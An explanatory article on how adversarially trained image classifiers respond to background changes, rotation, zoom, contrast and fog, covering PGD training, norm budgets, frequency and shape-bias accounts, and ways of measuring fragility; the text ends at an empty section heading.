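# How adversarially trained image classifiers respond to background changes, rotation and zoom

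## What adversarial training protects against

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on labelled example pictures. In 2013 researchers reported that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to a picture, often invisible to people, can make such a network misclassify it. Adversarial training is the best-known defence. It trains the network only on pictures that an attack has altered, within a fixed limit, to make them as hard as possible to classify. Networks trained this way resist small pixel changes far better than ordinary ones. Several studies, most of them from 2018 to 2023, found that they can also lose more accuracy than ordinary networks when somebody replaces a picture's background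 or rotates, shifts or zooms the picture.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Classifiers usually take pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, which makes 150,528 values in all. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one brightness step is 1/255.

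The network passes the values through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the classifier picks the first class. Only the differences between scores matter, so the probability of a class can fall while its own score stays the same. If the third score rises from 1 to 5, the probability of the first class drops from 86.7% to 46.8%. These probabilities also depend on the pictures used in training. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the output as representing the distribution of labels given the input and the training set so far.

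Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.14 if that probability is 86.7%, and 4.14 if it is 1.6%. For each weight, the training procedure computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change that would raise the loss, and moves the weight slightly the opposite way to lower the loss. A network trained this way on unaltered pictures is called a standard model.

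### Adversarial examples

The same calculation works on the pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to each brightness value shows how to change the image to make the classifier fail. Szegedy and colleagues used a related optimisation to find the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and called the altered images adversarial examples. For AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, the typical change per value was about 0.0065, which is less than two brightness steps. In one set of their pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

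*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to their sum over many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative weight raises the score by εmn. With 150,528 values and ε = 4/255, this raises the score as much as changing about 2,361 values of weight m from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size has little effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel.

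Their fast gradient sign method applies the idea to a whole network in one step, adding ε times the sign of the gradient to every input value. In their best-known picture, the change per value was the smallest that an 8-bit image can record. The review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture, reports that the network classified it as "panda" with 57.7% probability before the change and as "gibbon" with 99.3% probability after it. The problem remains despite newer theory, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats it as needing explanation.

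### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on their own adversarial examples, giving half the weight in the loss to clean pictures and half to altered ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this cut a network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. One-step attacks turned out to be a weak teacher, however. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on large one-step changes overfitted to them and had no resistance to attacks that take several steps. They wrote down the goal first and derived the training from it:

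$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct class, L for the loss and δ for a change to the picture. S is the set of changes the attacker can make. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the change in S that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses the weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Standard training is the special case in which S contains only "no change".

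Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss here. For a limit of ε on each value it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the permitted set around the training picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
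4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2. A value of 100 may then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

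A seven-step search might miss the worst possible change to a picture. To check, the same researchers restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The searches ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, which suggests that a much worse change is at least hard to find by following gradients.

Their adversarially trained classifier, or robust model, kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack within the limits used in training. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) measured 0.00% accuracy for a standard model under an attack of practically the same size. The robust model had lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test pictures, at 87.3% against 95.2% for a standard model of the same architecture.

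### Norms and budgets

Everything therefore depends on S. An adversarial example has two parts, in the account of Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*: the classifier's label changes, and the altered picture still looks similar to the original. Nobody has a formula for "looks similar", so researchers use the size of the pixel change in its place, measured by a norm. Two are common:

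$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between two pictures. All pictures within distance ε of the original form a ball around it, and ε is called the perturbation budget. In an ℓ∞ ball, every value can change by the full ε at once. An ℓ2 ball limits the combined size of the changes, so an attacker can change many values slightly or a few values by more.

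*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of robust models, set the perturbation budgets that most later work follows. It has only an ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) gives 3.0 as the commonly used ℓ2 budget for ImageNet.

| Pictures | Norm | Usual budget | Budget spread evenly over all values |
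|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 brightness steps each |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ℓ2 | 0.5 | about 2.3 steps each |
| ImageNet (150,528 values) | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 steps each |
| ImageNet (150,528 values) | ℓ2 | 3 | about 2 steps each |

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can turn three pixels from black to white by concentrating the whole change on them. *Auto-ART* (2026) still gives an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as the standard setting for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 ranked models at that budget and 30 for ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

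A classifier has pixel robustness on a picture if it classifies the picture correctly under every pixel change within the allowed limit. Checking every change would take too much computation, so evaluators run several strong attacks and count the pictures the classifier still gets right under all of them. This count is an upper bound on the number of pictures on which the classifier is robust.

### Where ordinary changes fall

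If an object fills half of a 224-by-224 image, changing the background from mid-grey to white changes each of the 75,264 background values by about 0.5. The ℓ2 size of this change is √(75,264 × 0.5²), or about 137, which is 46 times the ℓ2 budget of 3. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.5, about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. To stay within the ℓ2 budget, a uniform background change would have to be smaller than three brightness steps on the 0–255 scale.

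For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues put the largest possible ℓ2 distance between two pictures of this size at about 388, and the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. So repainting the background moves the picture roughly as far in ℓ2 distance as replacing it with an unrelated photograph. Pasting in the background of another photograph changes only half the values. If the typical difference of 130 is spread evenly over the picture, the distance is then about 92, which is still 30 times the budget.

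Rotation and zoom look gentler, and people barely notice them when they are small, but they can change pixel values a lot because the content moves while the pixel grid stays fixed. Rotating a picture by an angle θ about its centre moves the content at (u, v) to (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ), so the movement grows with distance from the centre. A one-degree rotation moves content at the middle of a border by nearly two pixels, and a 2% zoom moves it slightly more. Each pixel then shows content that was previously nearby. This hardly changes the values in a patch of clear sky, but along an object's outline a dark pixel can become light.

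Shifting an image by one pixel can exceed both the ℓ2 budget of 3 and the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, even if the image has only one edge. If the left part is black and the right part is white, a one-pixel sideways shift can change a column of 224 pixels, or 672 values, from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 change is √672, about 26, and the ℓ∞ change is 1, the largest possible. With a softer edge, at a contrast of 0.3, the ℓ2 change would still be 7.8. For the black-and-white edge, the ℓ2 budget allows a shift of about a ninth of a pixel, and the ℓ∞ budget allows one sixty-fourth. Real photographs have many edges, which increase the ℓ2 change. Moved content also rarely lands exactly on the pixel grid, so the software blends neighbouring values, which alters fine texture.

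*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls this a "blind spot" of attacks defined by norm balls, because a one-pixel shift that nobody would notice can lie outside the ball and still cause a wrong prediction. Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured its distance from the original. None stayed within the usual balls.

### Missing protection and actual harm

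Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attacks by what the attacker is allowed to do. Norm balls are an attempt to capture changes that a person could not detect. A new background or a ten-degree rotation belongs with what they call content-preserving changes, which may be obvious as long as the content survives. The usual choice of S in the min-max objective excludes such changes, so lowering the objective does not directly constrain how the model classifies the changed images. Adversarial training is therefore not designed to protect against these changes, and any resistance a robust model has to them must come from another source, such as the variety of the training photographs or the random crops and flips that Mądry and colleagues, like most people who train classifiers, also applied.

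None of this shows that adversarial training does harm. A standard model has no guarantee outside the ball either, since its objective covers only unaltered pictures. The distance of these changes from the original picture can explain why a robust model might do no better than a standard one. For it to do worse, training inside the ball must also change something that matters outside it. This is plausible, since Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robust and standard classifiers can come to depend on very different features of a picture. In principle, this difference could help as easily as hurt, and Croce and colleagues list resistance to unseen kinds of change among the possible uses of pixel robustness.

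Three outcomes of adversarial training are easy to confuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standard model classifies 90% of unaltered pictures correctly and 70% of rotated ones. If a robust model also scores 90% and 70%, adversarial training has neither helped nor hurt against rotation. If it scores 82% and 62%, it is less accurate on both sets but still loses 20 points to rotation. If it scores 82% and 50%, it loses 32 points and has become more fragile to rotation. Someone who compared only the rotated pictures would see the robust model trailing in both of the last two cases, by 8 points and 20 points. A larger network or more training data might recover the 8 points, which match the drop on unaltered pictures. The other 12 would suggest that adversarial training changes how the classifier handles rotation.

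## The race-car image and sensitivity to background colour

The simplest background test keeps an object fixed, changes what is behind it and records the probability of the correct class. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) includes such a test with a race car. The paper introduced Perturber, a web application that shows immediately how a classifier's probabilities change as a user adjusts a three-dimensional scene with sliders. A robust model gave the ImageNet class "racer" a probability of 11% with the car on grass and 7% with uniform green behind it. The standard model's predictions hardly changed.

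The background was blurred but stayed green, so the published example is more about losing the grass than about colour. A test of colour would use the same car with a red, blue or white background.

Both models use Inception-V1, an older convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans a picture with small filters. Sietzen and colleagues made the robust version by starting from the standard model's weights and training on PGD attacks for about 50,000 more steps. They stopped at a top-5 training error of around 0.5, so the correct class was missing from the network's five highest-ranked classes about half the time. A network that weak will seldom give any class high confidence, so 11% for a computer-rendered car is less surprising than it looks.

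The race-car example came up when five machine-learning researchers, two of whom had helped design the tool, explored it freely, looking for unexpected behaviour. Two of them noticed that the robust model was sensitive to backgrounds, and three were surprised by its reaction to changes such as zooming and rotation. People who look for failures will find some in any network, and one user made the standard model's answer change rapidly by sliding a dog across the picture. The researchers therefore ran further tests with another architecture and with photographs whose backgrounds are deliberately misleading. A robust ResNet-50 classified 12.3% of these photographs correctly, compared with 22.3% for a standard ResNet-50 and 11.1% for guessing.

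### Reading a change in probability

With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the gap g between their scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A gap of 1, 0 or −1 gives a probability of 0.73, 0.50 or 0.27. A background that costs the correct class two units of score can therefore turn a fairly confident right answer into a fairly confident wrong one, which looks dramatic on a screen. With 1,000 classes, the same arithmetic works if one compares the class with all its rivals together:

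$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_{\text{racer}} - \ln\sum_{j\neq\text{racer}} e^{z_j}$$

The car's log-odds are −2.09 at 11% and −2.59 at 7%, so removing the grass lowered them by half a unit. The same drop would take a class from 50% to 38%, but from 99% only to 98.4%.

This weakens the comparison with the standard model. If the standard model gave the car 99%, an equally large shift in its scores would barely have changed that probability. Perturber can display scores instead of probabilities, which avoids this problem, but one network's scores may span a wider range than another's. When Sietzen and colleagues measured how predictions change as an object turns, they compared the scores of the top ten classes across seven viewing angles and divided the differences by the standard deviation of all the scores in a reference view. By that measure, the robust model's predictions fluctuated considerably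 more than the standard model's for three of the four objects. The same scaling would also work for comparing background colours.

Robust models also tend to be underconfident, meaning that the probability they give their answers is lower than the share of those answers that turn out right. A plausible reason is that adversarial training fits the probabilities to attacked pictures, which the network gets wrong much more often than clean ones, so the probabilities would be too low for clean pictures. Low confidence makes small shifts easier to see, since a slight change of score moves a probability of 11% about ten times as far as one of 99%. These shifts may still leave the answer unchanged, because a class with a probability of 7% remains the model's answer if none of the other 999 classes has a higher one.

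### Controls for a colour test

Anyone can test sensitivity to background colour by replacing everything around a race car in a photograph with a single colour, recording the score and probability of "racer", and repeating with other colours. Any network's outputs should change somewhat, because the background pixels feed into the scores too. The test therefore needs several controls to isolate the effect of adversarial training.

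Colour changes can also affect standard models, so the same pictures have to be tested on a standard model of the same architecture. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that separates a picture into hue, saturation and brightness, then shifts its colours while keeping the object's shape recognisable. In *ColorFool* (2020), natural-looking recolouring fooled three standard classifiers, a ResNet-50, a ResNet-18 and an AlexNet. Both attacks recolour pictures specifically to cause errors, so they measure a worst case, unlike a test with a handful of arbitrary backgrounds.

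Testing many colours also helps explain why the probability falls on a particular background. If a green car's probability falls on a green background, the network may associate green with another class, or the car's outline may have faded into the background. Only a grid of car colours and background colours can separate these explanations. Patterned backgrounds are also worth testing, since on one of them in *ImageNet-E* (2023) all the networks trained for various kinds of robustness did worse than a standard ResNet-50.

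Cutting out an object leaves traces, such as a hard edge or a thin halo of the old background. Pasting the cut-out car back onto its original background shows how much of the effect comes from the cutting. Rendered scenes avoid this problem, but it is unclear how well a rendered car represents a photographed one. Zoomed and rotated copies of each picture show whether the colour effect holds only at one size and angle. The test needs many pictures from many classes, because the result for a single car may be peculiar to that car.

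*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested one background colour, white, after finding that the image most resistant to attack in one class of a robust model had a white background. Replacing the backgrounds of other images in that class with white raised the model's accuracy under attack from 26.2% to 40.3% but barely changed its predictions on unattacked images. A test that recorded only the predicted class on clean images would have missed nearly all of this effect.

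Training data can also make a classifier depend on colour even when colour is irrelevant to the task. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which classifiers learn from handwritten digits on blue backgrounds and are tested on red ones. The original digits are bright on black, so the software can change the background by recolouring every nearly black pixel, without cutting out the digit. After 20 passes through the training data, the best classifiers trained with a model of how the background colour may vary beat the baselines by as much as 35%. The baselines' accuracy on red backgrounds appeared to fall as training went on.

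### Uniform colour as the lowest frequency

One explanation for a special sensitivity of robust models to background colour is based on the frequencies in a picture. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, with one set for each colour channel. The frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats across the picture. High frequencies represent fur, grass and pixel noise, and low frequencies represent broad regions of light and shade. The wave at frequency zero is constant, and its size gives the average brightness of the channel. A picture of one uniform colour contains only frequency zero.

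Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how three networks respond to each wave separately: a standard model, an adversarially trained one and one trained on pictures with random noise. They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test pictures,

$$\tilde{x}_{i,j} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where U is the wave at position (i, j) in the frequency grid, scaled to an ℓ2 size of 1, v is the chosen size of the change and r is +1 or −1 at random. With v = 4, far above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The robust model did much better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the very lowest. In a second test, the researchers added random noise of size 8 confined to a band of frequencies. When the band held only the few lowest, the standard model had less than half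 the error rate of the other two. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits the same general pattern to a separate 2019 study by Tsuzuku and Sato as well.

A limit on pixel changes would produce this effect because natural pictures have most of their content at low frequencies. A small change can swamp the faint high-frequency part of a picture but has little effect on the strong low-frequency part, so a network that has to withstand such changes does best to depend on the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues' attacks fit this explanation. The changes that fooled the standard model were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, while those that fooled the robust model were concentrated at low frequencies, as the content of natural pictures is.

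Low frequencies also carry information about the class. The same researchers filtered ImageNet pictures until only globs of colour remained, and a network trained and tested on them still classified more than 30% correctly. Another network reached 50% accuracy on high-frequency detail that people can hardly see.

Findings like these contributed to a 2019 exchange in the online journal Distill. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, a co-author of the frequency study, argued that adversarial-example researchers should broaden their definition of robustness. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had earlier claimed that adversarial examples arise because networks use features that predict the class well but that tiny changes can flip. In their reply, they welcomed the high-frequency results as consistent with this claim and agreed that models need to withstand a much broader set of changes. Which features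 count as fragile depends on the changes permitted. The usual limits on pixel changes are too small to turn a green background red, so nothing in adversarial training should discourage a network from using background colour.

### Less texture, more shape

If a robust model responds less to fine detail, it should depend less on texture and more on the object's outline. Standard networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. They will most likely label a picture of an elephant with a lion's skin "lion", while most people say "elephant".

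Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on transformed pictures that no network had seen in training. They restyled one set to look like paintings, which destroys the texture but keeps the overall shapes. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, so they added an "underfit" network, trained on unaltered pictures but only to about the accuracy of the robust networks, and scored each network only on pictures it had classified correctly before the restyling.

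On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, the standard model kept 16.8% of its correct answers, the underfit one 9.8%, and a robust one with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 kept 19.8%. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set with 200 classes, where the same models kept 7.3%, 7.2% and 18.8%. Lower accuracy alone evidently does not produce the effect, since the underfit model kept no more of its answers than the standard one. But even the robust model lost about four in five of its correct answers, so it has hardly learned to recognise shapes as people do.

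Another of their transformations pushes every pixel value v, between 0 and 1, towards black or white:

$$v' = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac12$$

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. At p = 8 a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at very large p only a black-and-white drawing remains. The robust models lost less accuracy than the standard ones as p grew. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports the same advantage on painted, black-and-white and silhouette pictures. Visualisations in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) also suggest that robust networks respond to larger structures.

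Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) ran the broadest check, in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*. They tested publicly available ImageNet models of several sizes, adversarially trained with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, on 17 sets of altered pictures for which earlier researchers had collected human answers. On pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape 17.4% of the time. Adversarially trained versions chose it 44.0% (ℓ2 budget of 3) and 43.1% (ℓ∞ budget of 4/255) of the time, and people chose it 77.6% of the time. Adversarial training also made transformers, a newer kind of network that relates all parts of a picture to one another, choose the shape more often.

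A shape-biased network can still be sensitive to the background, because it needs contrast between an object and its background to find the outline. Robust models have a weakness when it comes to this contrast. The outline itself is a core feature, since it belongs to the object, so if contrast is sufficient, the background should have little effect on a network that relied on outlines alone.

### Fog, contrast and brightness

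Fog and loss of contrast mainly change an image's low frequencies. Yin and colleagues tested models on both using CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption at five strengths. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the five strengths, in per cent, and its drop from clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Pictures | Standard model | Robust model | Points lost, standard | Points lost, robust |
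|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26 | 87.25 | – | – |
| Fog | 89.97 | 72.63 | 6.29 | 14.62 |
| Contrast | 82.25 | 77.00 | 14.01 | 10.25 |
| Brightness | 94.93 | 87.05 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| Glass blur | 56.77 | 80.17 | 39.49 | 7.08 |
| Shot noise | 67.73 | 82.75 | 28.53 | 4.50 |

The robust model does far better under blur and noise, which mainly affect high frequencies, but fog reduces its accuracy more than twice as much as the standard model's. The contrast result is less clear than summaries of this study suggest, because the robust model is less accurate there but started 9 points lower and lost fewer points. Brightness fits the low-frequency account worst. Brightening a picture is close to adding a constant to every value, which is a change at frequency zero, yet the robust model lost almost no accuracy.

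The contrast result is much stronger on ImageNet models. In tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 83.6% of pictures with altered contrast, while the two robust versions scored 32.1% and 29.3% and people scored 66.1%. A robust transformer fell from 98.9% to 47.6%.

Frequency may not be the whole reason. At 5% of normal contrast, black and white are about 13 brightness steps apart. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can remove eight of those steps by darkening a light pixel by four and lightening a dark one by four. A network trained to keep its answer through such changes learns to respond little to small differences, whatever their frequency, and a low-contrast picture contains only small differences. If that is the main cause, the contrast results are poor evidence about background colours, because a saturated red background is a large difference.

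Yin and colleagues also found a limit to their own account. They designed "fog noise", random noise with the same strength as real fog at every frequency, and trained a network on pictures containing it. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy under the heaviest real fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two changes that are equally strong at every frequency can therefore affect a network differently. They suggest that a network can learn to do without high frequencies more easily than low ones, because so much of a natural picture is at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also treats fog, haze and contrast as the harder cases for this reason.

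### From low frequencies to background colour

Experiments show that, at least on small pictures, adversarial training makes a network more resistant to high-frequency waves and less resistant to the lowest-frequency ones, which supports the early steps of the frequency explanation. On ImageNet, the evidence for this shift is indirect and comes from shape, contrast and similar tests. The 2019 study's ImageNet frequency maps include no adversarially trained network, only a standard model and networks trained on noisy or variously transformed pictures.

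Part of the link between low frequencies and backgrounds can be calculated. Suppose the background fills a fraction f of the picture and every value in it changes by the same amount c. The picture's average then changes by fc. If the picture has N values, the squared change is Nf²c² at frequency zero and Nfc² in total, so the share at frequency zero is f. If the object covers half the picture, half of the squared change is at frequency zero. The object's outline determines how the rest is spread over the other frequencies. For a centred square object of that size, about 79% of the total lies in the nine lowest positions of the frequency grid, the same band in which the robust CIFAR-10 model made more than twice as many errors as the standard one.

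A change of background colour is therefore mostly a low-frequency change, and more so the smaller the object. If the frequency account is right, the effect should grow as the car shrinks, which a colour test could check using the zoomed copies. This assumes that a robust model responds to a new background as it does to waves, which is an inference. The waves in the experiment covered the whole picture, including the object, while a new background leaves the object unchanged and alters the contrast along its outline. The brightness result also shows that even a nearly uniform change to the whole picture can be harmless.

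The evidence for an effect of colour itself is weaker than for brightness or contrast. Gavrikov and colleagues tested recognition without colour and with false colours. Without colour, the standard ResNet-50 scored 97.2% and the robust versions 92.8% and 91.3%. With false colours, the standard network scored 95.6% and the robust versions 90.7% and 91.1%. These differences are small beside the fall of more than 50 points under reduced contrast. A network that depended strongly on background hue should have done worse when the hue was removed. The background's brightness and its contrast with the object look like better explanations. However, these pictures had sixteen broad categories, and telling a race car from other kinds of car may depend more on colour than telling a car from an elephant.

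The race-car example fits the frequency account less well than one might expect. If the uniform green is close to the average colour of the grass, the swap barely changes frequency zero and removes the detail, to which robust models are supposed to respond less. The probability still fell. The network may have used larger structures in the grass, or it may have reacted to a car against a plain background, which few training photographs show. In either case, it would be relying on the surrounding scene, a spurious feature that a network can learn because it accompanies the class in training, and colour would be only one part of that scene. Recolouring the grass while keeping its texture, and blurring it while keeping its colour, would separate the effects of colour and texture. Perturber already has sliders for background blur and saturation.

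## Telling added fragility from lower accuracy

Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy than standard ones, so they score lower on almost any altered test set. As in the example with invented rotation scores, a lower score alone does not mean they are more fragile. A fair comparison has to account for their lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### Three measures of fragility

Let acc₁ be a model's clean accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on shifted pictures, meaning pictures that somebody has altered or collected in a different way. Three measures compare the two:

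$$\text{absolute drop} = acc_1 - acc_2 \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{acc_1 - acc_2}{acc_1} \qquad \text{effective robustness} = acc_2 - \beta(acc_1)$$

The absolute drop is the number of percentage points of accuracy lost. It favours weak models, because a model with 10% clean accuracy can lose at most 10 points, and one that gives every ImageNet picture the same label would lose none.

The relative drop is the accuracy lost under the shift divided by the clean accuracy. If no picture goes from wrong to right, it equals the share of correctly classified pictures that the model gets wrong after the shift. Zhang and Zhu used nearly the same measure on their restyled pictures. Comparing models this way assumes that a model with half the clean accuracy should lose half as many points, which is not guaranteed.

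Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted pictures with a prediction based on data from standard models rather than on an assumption. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a study of 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They plotted the clean accuracy of 78 standard models against their accuracy on shifted pictures, converted both to log-odds and fitted a straight line. This line, β, gives the accuracy that a standard model with a given clean accuracy usually reaches on the shifted pictures. A model with an effective robustness of zero does as well as its clean accuracy predicts, and a negative value is a sign of added fragility.

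The following numbers are invented. Suppose that for some shift the standard models lie on the line β(x) = 1.2x − 40, in per cent.

| Invented example | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy on shifted pictures | 56% | 38% |
| Absolute drop | 24 points | 22 points |
| Relative drop | 30% | 37% |
| Accuracy predicted by β | 56% | 32% |
| Effective robustness | 0 points | +6 points |

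The robust model is more fragile by relative drop and less fragile by the other two measures. Its effective robustness also depends on the line used. If β(x) were 0.8x − 8, the standard model would still lie on the line, but the robust model's predicted accuracy would be 40% and its effective robustness −2 points. The models used to fit the line must therefore include enough standard models with accuracies as low as those of the robust models.

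The standard model is still the better choice for the shifted pictures, because its accuracy on them is 18 points higher. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy minus that of the same model without the robustness training. Despite its name, this measure is unrelated to the relative drop. Here it is −18 points.

The same disagreement appears in real results. The table below uses accuracies on ImageNet pictures with 38 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather. ShuffleNet, a small standard network, has roughly the same clean accuracy as a robust ResNet-50.

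| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | 34.5 points | 45% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | 30.1 points | 48% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 47.9% | 23.9% | 24.0 points | 50% |
| Standard ShuffleNet, half width | 60.6% | 23.6% | 37.0 points | 61% |

On corrupted images, the robust versions of ResNet-50 lose fewer points than the standard one but a larger share of their correct answers. The robust model trained at 4/255 scores almost 9 points higher than ShuffleNet on these images, though its clean accuracy is only 2 points higher. Averaged over corruptions, then, the robust model's lower clean accuracy more than accounts for its lower score. Results vary by corruption, however, and the robust models are weak under reduced contrast.

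### Why robustness might cost accuracy

All three measures take the lower clean accuracy as a starting point. Tsipras and colleagues tried to explain it, with an artificial task in which a classifier has to decide whether a label y is +1 or −1. Their argument has four premises:

1. **One feature predicts the label well but imperfectly.** Feature x₁ equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise.
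2. **Many other features each predict it slightly.** There are d of them, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.
3. **Together, the weak features predict the label better than the strong one.** Their average has mean ηy and variance only 1/d. If η is 3/√d, the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. For 10,000 weak features, η is just 0.03.
4. **A small attack can reverse the weak features but not the strong one.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, an attacker can move every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while x₁, whose values are +1 and −1, barely moves.

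So no classifier can do very well on both clean and attacked data. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of clean cases, where the weak ones are right, and in about 95% of attacked cases, where the strong one is right. A classifier that follows the strong feature in a share s of these conflicts loses 0.05s of its clean accuracy and gains 0.95s under attack, 19 times as much. With s = 0.2 it has 99% clean accuracy and 19% under attack, with s = 0.8 it has 96% and 76%, and with s = 1 it has 95% on both.

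Their theorem states the limit in general. If a classifier is wrong on a share δ of clean data, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

They also proved that standard training of a simple linear classifier on this task gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases. Adversarial training loses clean accuracy because the classifier ignores the weak features.

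Whether photographs resemble this task is an empirical question. On MNIST, a standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while a robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. The researchers could also get a robust classifier without adversarial training, by using only the well-correlated pixels. Photographs, however, are far more complicated than handwritten digits. The argument is also only about clean accuracy, so it does not imply that a classifier without the weak features will lose more accuracy when the background changes or the picture is rotated.

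### Objections: data, model size and budget

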